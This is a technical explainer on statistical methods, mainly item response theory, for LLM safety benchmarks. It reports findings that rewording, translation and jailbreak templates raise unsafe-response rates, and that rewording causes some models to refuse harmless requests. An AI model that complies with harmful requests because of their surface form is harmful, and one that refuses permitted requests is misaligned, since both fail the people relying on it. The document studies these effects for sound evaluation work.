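P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]).

The first bracket describes the language model and the second describes the prompt:

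- θ is the language model's safety in English.
- δ is the change in that model's safety in another language.
- β is the prompt's difficulty in English, and α is its discrimination. These are the b and a of the ordinary 2PL.
- γ is the language's overall effect, which makes all prompts in that language harder or easier by the same amount.
- τ is the additional effect of the language on this one prompt, or in other words its DIF.

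For English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition.

For example, suppose a prompt has α = 1 and β = −1 and a language model has θ = 1 and δ = 0. In English, the probability of a safe response is σ(2) = 0.88. In a language with γ = 0.3, it is σ(1.7) = 0.85. If a bad translation of this prompt adds τ = 1.5, the probability drops to σ(0.2) = 0.55. An average score would show only that the language model failed more often, while the fitted terms show that most of the drop comes from one prompt. The effect of τ grows with the discrimination α. At α = 1, a τ of 1.5 divides the odds of a safe response by about 4.5, but at α = 2.72, the average Zhang and colleagues estimated, it divides them by about 59.

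### Why the terms need anchors

Suppose every language model fails more often in Swahili, by an amount equal to 0.5 on the difficulty scale. We could explain this by setting γ to 0.5, τ to 0.5 for every prompt, or δ to −0.5 for every language model, with the other two parameters at zero in each case. All three versions predict the same responses, so more data would never show which is right.

To separate γ from τ, Zhang and colleagues chose 40 of the 315 prompts as anchor items, which they assumed to be about equally affected by each language. They set aside prompts with pass rates below 5 percent or above 95 percent, which carry little information, then calculated Lord's chi-squared between English and each other language and kept the 40 with the lowest average. A tight prior holds the anchors' τ very close to zero, so γ has to account for any shift the anchors share. The other prompts get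 a horseshoe prior, which pulls most values of τ towards zero but lets a few be large if the responses support it, because most translations are expected to work and a few to go badly wrong.

If the anchors are wrong, the error spreads to all the other prompts. Suppose clumsy translation made the 40 anchors 0.5 harder in Swahili but did not affect the other prompts. If the anchors alone fix the scale, γ is estimated at 0.5 and every well-translated prompt gets a τ of −0.5. A researcher would wrongly conclude that Swahili is a difficult language with 275 unusually easy prompts. The ranking of language models within Swahili would not change, because the error is the same for all of them.

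Zhang and colleagues tested their selection method on simulated data, where they knew which prompts had DIF. When half the prompts had DIF, with equal numbers becoming harder and easier, only 4 percent of the chosen anchors were bad. When all the affected prompts became harder, 60 percent were bad, which is worse than choosing at random. The method selects prompts that behave like the rest, so it fails if the rest have shifted in the same direction. When the shifts were drawn from the study's own estimates of τ, 27 percent were bad, but those estimates depend on the anchors being tested, so Zhang and colleagues treat this result only as a consistency check.

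The formula also assumes that a prompt has the same discrimination in every language, so it allows only for uniform DIF. A separate check, based on total scores instead of the fitted scale, flagged anchors for non-uniform DIF in an average of three of the nine other languages, compared with 5.6 for the remaining candidates. The anchors are therefore more stable than the other prompts, but not fully stable.

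Anchors do not separate γ from δ, because adding the same amount to γ and to every language model's δ leaves all predictions unchanged, whatever the anchors' τ. The estimates of δ outside English average −0.26, but only the priors determine how much of a general decline is attributed to less safe models (δ) and how much to a harder language (γ). The split matters because readers may respond differently to a less safe model than to a harder language. If every chatbot complies more often in Swahili, people who use them in Swahili face a risk, even if the statistical model attributes the whole effect to difficulty. Comparisons between language models in the same language are more reliable, because the difference between their δ does not depend on this split.

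### What the multilingual study found

Of the 61 configurations, 22 gave unsafe responses most often in English, although earlier work had led researchers to expect the highest rates in languages with little training data. The 22 were all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Grok's unsafe rate was 22.0 percent in English and 12.3 percent in Bengali. Several configurations share a base model, so the 22 represent only six different models. But 22 of 53 configurations also did worst in English on XSafety, whose prompts were translated with Google Translate.

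A chatbot that fails to understand a request may look safe because it refuses or gives a useless answer. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues had a language model look for signs of incomprehension in Grok's responses. It found them in 2.2 percent of responses, and removing these changed the unsafe rates by less than one percentage point. The check would miss a response that misreads the request but sounds sensible, but incomprehension would have to be far more common than 2.2 percent to explain the gap. The gap does not depend on the item response model, because every configuration answered the same prompts in every language and the raw rates already show it.

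The prompt-specific term τ can help find individual mistranslated prompts, which the rates for whole languages cannot do. In Bengali, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car", and language models that answered this harmless question failed the item. Its τ was 8.2, one of the highest in the study. Among the 50 most extreme values of τ in the languages that native speakers checked, six belonged to severe mistranslations, compared with about two expected by chance.

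Translation quality nevertheless explains only about 1 percent of the variance in τ, the square of a correlation of roughly −0.10 between τ and automatic measures of translation quality. These measures agree only weakly with native speakers (correlations of 0.09 in Chinese and 0.29 in Bengali), which would hide part of any relationship. But the native speakers' own ratings of 945 translated prompts also had almost no correlation with τ (−0.01). A few very bad translations can still produce the largest outliers while accounting for little of the overall variation. Native speakers also looked at 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme τ and saw a possible cultural explanation for 12, including one that asked for someone's US Social Security number.

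An extreme τ may also reflect something odd about the English version of a prompt, since English is the baseline. The hot-wiring prompt has seven of the 15 highest values, in seven different languages, so perhaps language models refuse its English wording unusually readily. When Zhang and colleagues used other languages as the baseline, the lists of the 100 highest values had an average Jaccard index of 0.38, meaning that two lists shared about 55 prompts. Such a list can help someone repairing a benchmark choose which prompts to inspect, but it doesn't prove that those prompts are faulty.

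The choice of baseline also affects the ranking by θ, because θ alone describes safety in the baseline language. Rankings with different baselines correlated at 0.88 on average. The original θ correlated at 0.81 with the unsafe rate pooled over all ten languages, and 43 percent of configurations differed by ten or more places between the two rankings. Within a single language, θ + δ agreed much more closely with the unsafe rate. A multilingual ranking should therefore average θ + δ over the languages the evaluator cares about.

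The estimates are very stable against random noise. When Zhang and colleagues split the data in half, the estimates from the two halves correlated at 0.995 for θ and 0.904 for τ. But both halves contained the same translations and the same judge's labels, so a mistranslation would raise τ equally in each. The correlations therefore cannot establish that the terms are interpreted correctly.

Predicting held-out responses is a harder test. The main baseline was a lookup table of each prompt's pass rate in each language, calculated from the language models in the training data. The scores are AUC, where random guessing gets 0.5.

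| Held-out responses | Full model | Model without τ | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random fifth | 0.940 | 0.888 | 0.896 |
| One family of language models | 0.834 | 0.807 | 0.863 |
| One language | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.500 |

When random responses are held out, the full model predicts best because it uses information about the language model as well as the prompt. Without τ, it predicts worse than the table of plain pass rates, so the prompt-specific effects matter for prediction. When a whole family is held out, there are no responses from which to estimate θ for its members, and the table predicts better than the item response model's smoothed difficulties. The table is therefore the better choice for predicting which prompts a new developer's chatbot will fail before it is tested.

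The table has no data on a held-out language, so it can only score 0.500 there. A fairer baseline would be each prompt's average pass rate in the other nine languages, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it. The best simple baseline they tested was each language model's overall pass rate, which scored 0.701.

### Noise from sampling

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal on one run and compliance on the next. Before collecting data, Zhang and colleagues simulated language models that differed in only one trait. With one response per prompt, the first component of the pass rates accounted for 24 percent of the variance. With ten responses it accounted for 73 percent, and with 30 for more than 85. This is roughly what we would expect if averaging k responses divides the noise by k:

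0.24 / (0.24 + 0.76/10) = 0.76.

The figure of 24 percent describes results on single prompts and does not mean that θ is mostly noise, because θ combines hundreds of them. Repetition matters most for estimates about individual prompts, such as τ. For an average score it helps less than one might think. If V is the variance of the pass probability between prompts and W is the average variance between runs of the same prompt, then the squared standard error from n prompts with k runs each is

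(V + W/k) / n.

Suppose a model has a pass rate of 0.9 on 315 prompts, with a variance of V = 0.06 between prompts and W = 0.03 between runs of the same prompt. Running each prompt ten times instead of once lowers the standard error only from 0.017 to 0.014, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts. For accuracy on these 315 prompts alone, V drops out and the standard error falls from 0.010 to 0.003. An evaluator with a limited budget who wants to generalise beyond these prompts should therefore add prompts before adding runs.

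Even at temperature zero, a chatbot can word its responses to the same request differently. For *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) sent each of 370 harmful requests to two language models five times at temperature zero. For DeepSeek-V3, 98 percent of the repeats differed in wording. But no request that had received a safe response received an unsafe one on a repeat.

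Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found much more noise in some of their data. They sent prompts again to the same endpoints (the online services that run the language models) and counted how often the label changed. On Do-Not-Answer, with a classifier as judge, the label changed on 2.8 percent of items for the median endpoint. On TruthfulQA, where the judge measures similarity to reference answers and applies a cutoff, it changed on 25 percent. The two benchmarks differ in their prompts as well as their judges, so the judge may not explain the whole gap. But with a cutoff, a trivial change in wording can turn a pass into a fail. If repeated runs are independent, the variance within items is half the rate of label changes, or 0.125 for the median endpoint on TruthfulQA. The total variance of a pass-or-fail result can't exceed 0.25, so at least half of the variation in that endpoint's results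 is noise.

### Changes in a prompt's wording

A language model can give the same response every time to one wording of a harmful request and a different response to another wording, so a benchmark that uses one fixed wording for each request also misses this source of variation. *EvalSafetyGap*, a 2026 survey of evaluation failures, distinguishes repeatability, tested by running the same prompt again, from the robustness of the measurement, tested by changing the wording, the order of answers or the conversation before the question.

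Zhou and colleagues rewrote each of their 370 requests in four ways: a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, an English sentence with Chinese noun phrases, and an indirect or hypothetical question. They sent all the versions to five language models at temperature zero, with Claude as the judge. Depending on the model, between 5 and 13 percent of requests received a safe response in the original wording but an unsafe one in at least one rewritten version. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 14.9 percent of requests received an unsafe response in the original wording, and 27.8 percent received one in at least one of the five versions.

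Zhou and colleagues therefore call the original wording an optimistic estimate of unsafe behaviour. This holds for the worst case, which cannot improve as researchers add versions, but not for the average. Across the five language models, the mean unsafe rate was 12.4 percent in the original wording and between 7.9 and 12.5 percent in the others, so the original wording, if anything, slightly overstated average unsafe behaviour. The worst case is the relevant measure for evaluators worried about determined attackers, and the average for those interested in ordinary use.

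The rewording also changed the ranking of the language models. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest unsafe rate of the five in the original wording (18.9 percent) and the second lowest when the request was indirect (6.8 percent). In the multilingual model's terms, the overall effect of a wording (γ) is small, but its effects on particular language models and prompts are large. Some effects may be specific to one language model's response to one version of one prompt, and the formula has no term for these.

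Rewording can also change whether a model refuses a harmless request. In a control test with 250 harmless requests, each language model answered the original wording but refused another wording for between 6 and 18 percent of them. ParaGuard, a collection of about 10,000 prompts from *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025), has five variants of each starting prompt, so it is well suited to measuring these effects. The variants should not count as separate items, because that would violate local independence.

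### Judges as part of the measurement

The many-facet Rasch model handles judges by giving each one a severity, s. For a pass-or-fail label, it becomes

P = σ(θ − b − s).

A judge of severity 1 lowers a language model's probability of passing an item from 0.88 to 0.73, or from 0.98 to 0.95. If the same judge grades every response, the severity s is the same for every language model and cannot affect the ranking. If different judges grade different language models, as when comparing results from two papers, a severity term can correct the comparison, but only if the judges have graded some of the same responses. Without that overlap, a safe language model with a harsh judge can't be distinguished from an unsafe one with a mild judge.

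Education researchers have used this approach to check language models that score students' work, as *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) describes. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied it to hate speech. They had nine language models rate social media comments on ten questions, and placed the models on a scale derived from ratings by 11,143 people. All nine labelled comments as hateful more readily than the median person did.

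However, a single severity per judge was not enough. Sachdeva and Boudol added terms for each combination of judge and question, and 30 of the 90 differed significantly from zero. Relative to their overall severity, the language models applied the general label "hate speech" too readily, but were mostly less likely to rate a comment as dehumanising people or calling for violence. Severity also varied with the group a comment targeted, which is DIF in the judge instead of the item. Reversing the order of the questions lowered some judges' odds of choosing the more hateful rating, by a factor of up to 1.84. People, not chatbots, wrote the comments, so these effects may be larger or smaller on safety benchmarks.

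The wording of a judge's instructions can change a model's measured safety on HarmBench. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of the instructions, all with the same definition of harm, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 use each one to grade the same responses from six language models. DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 percent across the versions. The safest and least safe models kept their ranks, but some in the middle swapped. *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a 2026 study of judges' consistency, accordingly treats "the judge" as a language model together with its instructions.

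A single severity term could describe these differences well only if they shifted every language model by about the same amount in log-odds. Between the instructions that gave DeepSeek its lowest and highest rates, the log-odds of a harmful label rose by 1.4 for DeepSeek, 1.7 for Claude Sonnet and 0.5 for GPT-4.1, and did not change for MiniMax M2. These figures are rough because they ignore differences between items, but they are too far apart for one severity to fit well. Much of the problem comes from copyright requests, whose harmful rate varied by 39.6 percentage points between instructions, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. A separate severity for copyright would therefore probably fit much better. Scoring copyright separately might too, as the factor analyses of HarmBench also suggest.

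In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) use a graded response model, which extends the 2PL to ratings with several levels. They make small changes to a judge's instructions, such as typos, extra line breaks and synonyms, and give each version its own discrimination and thresholds. The quality of each judged response stays the same across versions, so they can attribute a change in ratings to the instructions. They compare a judge with human raters only if it is consistent across versions and most of the variation in its estimates reflects real differences between responses. The human comparison is necessary because a judge that always mistook long responses for unsafe ones would still be consistent.

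The multilingual study used GPT-5.2 as its only main judge, so its terms for language could contain some of the judge's errors. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, averaged 0.96 between GPT-5.2 and two human evaluators in English, but only about 0.73 in Bengali and Chinese. These figures are imprecise because they come from 30 responses per language. If GPT-5.2 is harsher in Bengali, the language will appear harder in the model. Disagreement between three different judges correlated only weakly with the size of τ (0.10), so judging errors probably do not explain most prompt-specific effects. That check is less useful for γ, since three judges can share a bias against a whole language.

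### Estimating several effects at once

A study with several languages, wordings, judges and runs needs a way to estimate all their effects together. HiBayES, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, does this with hierarchical models. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, start from the observation that evaluation data are nested: repeated runs belong to items, items to topics, and topics to broader domains. Their models add up an effect for each level, along with effects for language models and testing conditions. For a safety test, the sum might be

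log-odds of a pass = overall level + language model + prompt + language + wording + judge.

The Rasch model is the special case with terms only for language models and prompts. Evaluators can add interaction terms, such as judge by category, where they expect one effect to depend on another. Including a discrimination parameter for each prompt requires extending this additive model, because the parameter multiplies the other terms.

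In a hierarchical model, the effects of one kind, such as all the wording effects, come from a common distribution whose spread the data help to estimate. This produces partial pooling, in which each estimate moves towards the group's average by an amount that depends on how uncertain it is. Suppose wording effects have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3, and one wording has a raw estimate of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.4. The weight on the raw estimate is

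0.3² / (0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.36,

and the pooled estimate is 0.18. With enough data to reduce the standard error to 0.1, the weight is 0.9 and the estimate is 0.45. Weak evidence of a large effect therefore counts for little until more evidence arrives.

Luettgau and colleagues contrast this with the usual practice of averaging the runs and comparing two averages with a t-test, which discards the variation between runs and needs a correction when there are many comparisons. They say that hierarchical models give stable estimates even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. Much of that stability comes from the prior and from the other groups, which is a drawback when an evaluator is looking for exceptions. If a chatbot complies with three of five requests about pathogens and almost no other requests, pooling will pull its estimated failure rate on pathogens well below 60 percent. An evaluator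 should therefore also report the raw count of three failures in five.

A hierarchical model can separate two effects only if they vary independently in the data. In a second experiment, Zhang gave three judges different sets of instructions, and GLM-5 received all the ones that turned out to be strict. The average harmful rate was 14.2 percent with GLM-5, 8.6 percent with MiniMax M2 and 7.9 percent with Claude Sonnet. In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet's average was about 17 percent with GLM-5's instructions and about 12 percent with MiniMax M2's, so it was the harshest of the three on equal instructions. Zhang warns that the second experiment does not cleanly separate judges from instructions, and no statistical model could have done so from its data alone. Having every judge grade a shared sample of responses with every set of instructions would have made the two effects separable.

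## What goes wrong when prompts or models are not independent?

Terms for language, wording and judge remove some of the influences that responses share. Under local independence, whatever remains is separate noise on each item, so researchers can multiply probabilities. The probability of a language model's whole pattern of passes (x = 1) and fails (x = 0) is

L(θ) = Π P^x (1 − P)^(1 − x),

with one factor for each item. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is why information adds up over items and a long test looks precise. If the items share something besides θ, the product is wrong and so is the precision.

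Prompts in a safety benchmark can easily depend on one another. Researchers may put one harmful request into many jailbreak templates, such as a role-play or a fictional story, and a chatbot that refuses to write a phishing email in one template will often refuse in the others. Translations of a prompt also share its subject. The turns of a conversation are linked more directly, because each response becomes part of the next input. For example, a chatbot that has supplied half of a recipe will probably supply the rest.

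A judge can cause correlated scores on otherwise unrelated items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues scored AdvBench by string matching against a list of refusal phrases. If a language model declines some requests in words that are not on the list, it is marked as failing all of those items. A quirk of the judge that affected every item equally would be harder to notice, because it would shift the estimate of θ and leave no trace in the residuals.

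### Ten copies of one request

Suppose a benchmark contains ten near-copies of a phishing request, each with a = 1 and b = 0, and a language model with θ = 0 takes it. Each copy has P = 0.5 and gives 0.25 units of information. If the responses were independent, the ten copies would give 2.5 units, for a standard error of 1/√2.5 = 0.63. But if the response to one copy determines the responses to the other nine, all ten together give only 0.25 units, and the standard error is 1/√0.25 = 2.0.

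Ten refusals also look like much stronger evidence of safety than they are, because the last nine add no information. One refusal is 2.7 times as probable at θ = 1 as at θ = −1, and the product formula raises this ratio to the tenth power, about 22,000. With a standard normal prior, the estimate of θ is 0.40 after one refusal and 1.63 after ten.

Real variants are rarely perfect copies. If the noise on k equally informative items correlates at ρ, they are worth about

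k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent items. With ρ = 0.2, ten items are worth 3.6, and the standard error in the example is 1.06.

Copies of a prompt distort the estimate as well as its margin of error. In a test of eleven different requests where every pair correlates at 0.1, each request correlates at 0.43 with the total score. If someone replaces one of them, a phishing request, with ten perfect copies of it, each copy's correlation with the total rises to 0.93, and each other request's correlation falls to 0.25.

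A similar problem arises in the 2PL, which gives an item a high discrimination when its passes and fails follow θ closely, although θ is estimated from the same items. Because the copies agree with one another, they dominate θ, appear to discriminate very well and gain still more weight. The resulting θ mostly measures a model's tendency to refuse to write phishing emails. An average score is also distorted, because phishing now makes up half of it, but the 2PL gives phishing more than half the weight. The Rasch model gives the copies the same weight as the average does.

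### Checking pairs of items with Q3

The usual check for such links is Q3, a statistic that Wendy Yen proposed in 1984. Q3 is the correlation between two items' residuals across all the language models. A residual is x − P, the difference between a language model's result and the fitted item response model's prediction. For example, a language model that fails an item it had a 0.8 chance of passing has a residual of −0.8. A high Q3 means that language models that do worse than predicted on one item tend to do worse than predicted on the other.

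High Q3 values may come from a common template or from a second trait. *The Course Difficulty Analysis Cookbook* (2025), which applies item response models to university grades, found that high Q3 values were more common in simulated data with two traits than in data with one.

Analysts commonly inspect pairs of items that correlate above 0.2, although *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) notes that published thresholds vary widely. A fixed threshold works badly when there are few test-takers, because correlations between unrelated items then vary more widely around zero. With 29 language models, about 14 percent of unrelated pairs would exceed 0.2 by chance, compared with about 6 percent with 61 models and 0.3 percent with 192.

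Q3 is also biased, and the bias can be negative or positive. When θ is estimated from the same responses as the residuals, each language model's residuals nearly cancel out, which pushes Q3 slightly below zero. Analysts often correct for this by subtracting the average Q3 of all item pairs to get an "adjusted" Q3. Errors in θ push Q3 up. If a language model's θ is estimated too low, the model will do better than predicted on both items, and both residuals will tend to be positive.

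A simulated reference deals with both problems. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, used one for criteria that a judge applies to answers on medical, scientific and other questions. The items were the criteria for one question, and the test-takers were 48 answers to it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fit the item response model and calculate Q3 for each pair of items, estimating θ from the other items only.
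2. Use the fitted parameters to generate ten artificial response matrices of the same size, in which local independence holds exactly.
3. Refit the model to each artificial matrix and calculate Q3 in the same way.
4. Flag a real pair if its Q3 is further from zero than 95 percent of the artificial values.

Across four datasets, Q3 values averaged 0.045 in the real data and 0.061 in the simulated data, so the real average is not evidence of dependence. But 14 percent of the real pairs crossed the threshold, compared with the 5 percent expected under independence. Some had unusually high values and others unusually low ones, which offset each other in the average. Unusually high values were more common in the real data than in the simulated data among the most similarly worded pairs (18.5 percent compared with 11.2 percent), but not among the least similar pairs (3.7 percent in both).

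### Q3 on capability and safety benchmarks

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* reports Q3 for five benchmarks from a public leaderboard, most of which test reasoning or knowledge. The item parameters for each benchmark came from 3,467 to 4,680 language models, so chance can hardly explain Q3 values above 0.2.

| Benchmark | Mean Q3 | Pairs with adjusted Q3 above 0.20 | Above 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
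| HellaSwag | 0.004 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| GSM8K | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.011 | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| ARC | 0.011 | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| WinoGrande | 0.007 | 0.8% | 0.1% |

The paper concludes that local independence holds reasonably well and that the exceptions probably come from shared templates or topics. But even 1 percent of pairs can involve a large share of the items. HellaSwag has 5,600 items after filtering, so if that percentage holds across the whole benchmark, each item has on average about 56 partners with a Q3 above 0.2. The effect depends on whether these pairs are scattered or form tight clusters like the ten phishing requests, and the percentage doesn't distinguish the two. TruthfulQA, the only one of the five benchmarks that also appears in safety suites, has the highest share of such pairs.

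Zhang and colleagues used Q3 values, the leftover correlations between safety prompts, as evidence for a single trait. They compared the average within a harm category, 0.027, with the threshold of 0.2 and concluded that there was no meaningful dependence. But that threshold applies to single pairs of prompts, and many pairs can exceed it even when the average is far below it. The effect size they report implies a standard deviation of about 0.11 between pairs, so perhaps 4 to 6 percent of pairs exceed 0.2. With 61 test-takers, chance alone could produce that much scatter. Comparing the Q3 values with ones simulated without dependence would help to separate chance from real dependence.

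Small correlations can also matter when there are many prompts. In a category of 18 prompts, an average residual correlation of 0.027 multiplies the variance of the category's total by 1 + 17 × 0.027 = 1.46, which raises the total's standard error by about 21 percent.

Sorting pairs by harm category also doesn't test for dependence among translations and repeated runs of the same request. The study's formula has no term for one language model's weakness to one request. If a chatbot is weak to a request about a particular kind of stock-market fraud, that weakness can produce 100 failures across ten runs in each of ten languages.

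This makes the study's evidence for the 2PL weaker than its BIC comparison suggests. The published BIC values imply that the calculation treated all 1.9 million responses as independent. On that basis, giving each prompt its own discrimination increases twice the log-likelihood by about 96 per prompt. If a configuration's 100 responses to a request carried only as much information as one response, the increase would be about 1 per prompt, which is what chance would produce. The true figure must lie somewhere in between.

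### Remedies when the copies are known

The simplest remedy is to keep one prompt from each family of variants, or to merge the family into a single item. For example, a conversation can become one item that a language model passes only if every turn is safe. *The Course Difficulty Analysis Cookbook* treats merging as the standard response to pairs that fail the Q3 check, though its own analysis kept such pairs separate to compare several statistical models on the same courses.

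Merging ten templates requires a rule for what counts as a pass. Evaluators can require refusal in all ten to measure the worst case, or use the share of refusals to measure typical behaviour. Using the share calls for a graded response model.

A testlet model keeps every variant and adds a term for the family. (In education, a testlet is a group of questions about the same passage.) The formula becomes

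P = σ(a(θ − b + u)),

where u describes how much better or worse this language model does on this family than its θ would suggest. The values of u follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s. A chatbot that is unusually willing to write phishing emails gets a negative u, which explains its failures on all ten copies without a large drop in θ.

The standard error of θ from k equal copies is then roughly

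√(s² + 1 / (k a²P(1 − P))).

With s = 1, the ten phishing requests give a standard error of 1.18. A thousand would still give 1.0, because more phishing requests measure the chatbot's reaction to phishing more precisely but don't show how typical that reaction is of its other behaviour.

A bifactor model is more flexible because it gives each item one discrimination for θ and another for the family's own trait. A template that disguises the phishing request well can then depend on u less than a blunt one. The testlet model is the special case in which the two discriminations have the same ratio throughout a family. Both resemble the models with several traits, but analysts usually treat the family traits as nuisances and assume that they are unrelated to θ and to one another. Such models are hard to fit with few test-takers. With 29 language models, the estimate of s for each family is based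 on 29 deviations, none known precisely.

Evaluators who report average scores can use clustered standard errors, which need no item response model. They add up the deviations from the average within each prompt family, square each family's sum, add the squares, take the square root and divide by the number of items:

SE = √[Σ (family sum of (x − x̄))²] / n.

Suppose a benchmark puts each of 40 harmful requests into ten templates, and a language model refuses the same 36 requests in every template and complies with the other four. Its average refusal rate is 0.9. The usual formula, which assumes the 400 results are independent, gives a standard error of 0.015, while clustering by request gives 0.047.

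The same correction works for θ, with a(x − P) in place of x − x̄ and the total information in place of n. For ten refusals of the phishing request, the family's sum is 10 × 0.5 = 5, and 5 / 2.5 gives the correct standard error of 2.0. The method needs a few dozen families to be reliable. It corrects only the margin of error, so the copies still shift θ towards the model's results on their subject.

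### Finding links that nobody expected

All of these remedies require someone to identify the families first. A latent space item response model can find groups of related items from the responses alone. It places every language model and every item on a map, and the probability of a pass falls as the distance between them grows:

P = σ(θ − b − distance).

In a latent space item response model (LSIRM), items end up close together when the same language models do unexpectedly well or badly on them. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 1,348 language models and 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

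Within a task, items with the same correct answer often lay close together. On a yes-or-no task called Web of Lies, one language model answered all 122 "yes" items correctly and none of the 128 "no" items. Another did the reverse. For either model, the 250 items provide little more than one observation of which answer it habitually gives.

Luo and colleagues then added a term for how well each language model does on items that share a given correct answer. Two models had almost the same total, 3,253 and 3,239 correct, but on 2,158 items only one of them was right. Leaving the answer terms out of the scores, with every other estimate fixed, moved the first model from rank 396 to 814 and the second from 344 to 97. The median move across all 1,348 models was 61 places.

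A separate experiment with 17 language models gives a reason for caution about treating the second ranking as the corrected one. Luo and colleagues scored the same questions in two ways, by the option letter a model preferred and by the option text it preferred when no letters appeared. The two rankings correlated at 0.98. The researchers then added terms for letter habits to the analysis of the letter responses and excluded those terms from the scores. This moved the letter-based ranking further from the one obtained without letters, lowering the correlation to 0.88.

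The map is still useful for finding problems. In a sample of 100 language models, adding it to a statistical model that already had terms for each task and answer raised the typical probability assigned to a held-out response from 70.2 to 71.7 percent. Language models could show similar answer habits on multiple-choice safety tests such as SafetyBench and WMDP. Terms for correct answers would not help on a benchmark like HarmBench, where refusal is always the correct response, because there is only one category and a blanket habit of refusing is part of θ.

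### Language models that are near-copies

Calibration also multiplies probabilities across language models as if they were independent, so near-copies among the test-takers cause a similar problem. Developers release dated snapshots and smaller versions of a model, and distil models by training them to imitate a larger one. Researchers also add rows to the response matrix by running the same model at different temperatures. Treating these rows as independent makes the item parameters look more precise than they are. For the favourable item considered earlier, which has a discrimination of 1, the standard error of the discrimination is about 0.34 with 61 independent test-takers and 0.66 with 16.

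Those are the numbers of configurations and base models in the multilingual study. Configurations of the same base model differed in θ by only 0.044 on average, while configurations of different base models with nearly equal unsafe rates differed by 0.465. The intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in θ that lies between base models, was 0.997. The 61 configurations therefore provide about as much information on how θ varies as 16 independent models would. Configurations of the same base model were less alike on individual prompts, where their chance-corrected agreement (Fleiss' kappa) ranged from 0.48 to 0.76, so the extra configurations probably add some information about the items, as Zhang and colleagues argue.

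Refitting the item response model with one configuration for each of the 16 base models produced a ranking that correlated at 0.993 with the original, and no model moved more than one place. The values of θ changed by 0.58 on average, but the old and new values correlated at 0.999, so this was mostly a change of scale. English was the least safe language for 6 of the 16 models (37.5 percent), close to the 36.1 percent for the 61 configurations, but the standard error doubled from about 6 percentage points to 12.

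This refit should not change the ranking much, because each language model's θ depends mainly on its own thousands of responses and the mix of families stayed almost the same. Gemini supplied 24 of the 61 configurations and 6 of the 16 base models, and Grok supplied 16 of the configurations and 4 of the base models. Losing test-takers should harm the estimates for individual prompts more. The only published check on those estimates is the ranking of harm categories by τ, the prompt-specific effect of language, where theft still ranks first.

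Holding out a whole family of models is a harder test than holding out models at random. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* calibrated ARC, a science test, on 3,296 language models and then tested 321 held-out models from the Mixtral family. The average error in reconstructing accuracy was about 0.044, compared with about 0.033 for a random split, while the error in θ changed little. The error in θ was larger for newer models. With items calibrated on 2,998 models released before May 2024, it was between 0.126 and 0.162 for later models, depending on how precise the adaptive test had to be, compared with between 0.084 and 0.120 for the random split.

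These results come from a leaderboard with thousands of language models, so many families remain when one is held out. Safety studies have far fewer models, and the multilingual study's predictions became clearly worse when it held out a whole family.

An evaluator can measure this dependence by resampling whole families of language models and refitting each time, which gives wider and more realistic margins of error for the item parameters. With only five families, these margins would be very rough, and leaving out each family in turn and reporting which discriminations change is more informative. For calibration, adding a language model from a new developer helps more than adding a fifth temperature setting for a model already in the set.

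## How can results from different benchmarks be put on one scale?

The comparisons so far have mostly assumed that all language models take the same items. Published results rarely fit that assumption, because developers choose which benchmarks to report and few people rerun older models on newer tests. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 language models on 133 benchmarks. Even after dropping the models and benchmarks with the fewest results, they had scores for only 23.3 percent of the possible model-benchmark pairs. An item response model can compare language models that took different tests only if something connects the tests.

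### Why separate fits give separate scales

The zero point of θ is a convention, and in the 2PL the unit is arbitrary too. If we double every θ and every b and halve every discrimination a, a(θ − b) stays the same for every response. More data cannot determine the zero point or the unit, because every choice fits any data equally well.

Each separate calibration has its own zero and unit. Spagliardi and colleagues fitted their six benchmarks separately, so their θ values for HarmBench and SafetyBench can't be compared directly, just as temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit can't.

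### Linking through shared items or shared models

Converting scores from one scale to another takes two numbers, a multiplier k and a shift m:

θ₁ = kθ₂ + m, b₁ = kb₂ + m, a₁ = a₂ / k.

Shared items are one way to find k and m. Suppose three prompts appear in both benchmarks, with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 on the first scale and 0, 0.5 and 1 on the second. The gaps between prompts are twice as large on the first scale, so k is 2, and m must be −1. A language model with a θ of 1.5 on the second scale then has a θ of 2 on the first. Real estimates contain errors and won't line up exactly, so analysts can choose k and m to match the mean and standard deviation of the shared difficulties. The conversion is right only if the shared prompts, called anchor items, work the same way in both benchmarks. A prompt can't serve as an anchor if its judge is strict in one benchmark and lenient in the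 other.

Language models that took both benchmarks can also link the two scales, with their θ values used in place of the item difficulties. Unlike pupils, language models don't tire and can take any number of tests, so this is usually the easier link for safety benchmarks. This link also corrects for a judge who is equally harsh on every language model, because that harshness only raises the estimated difficulties.

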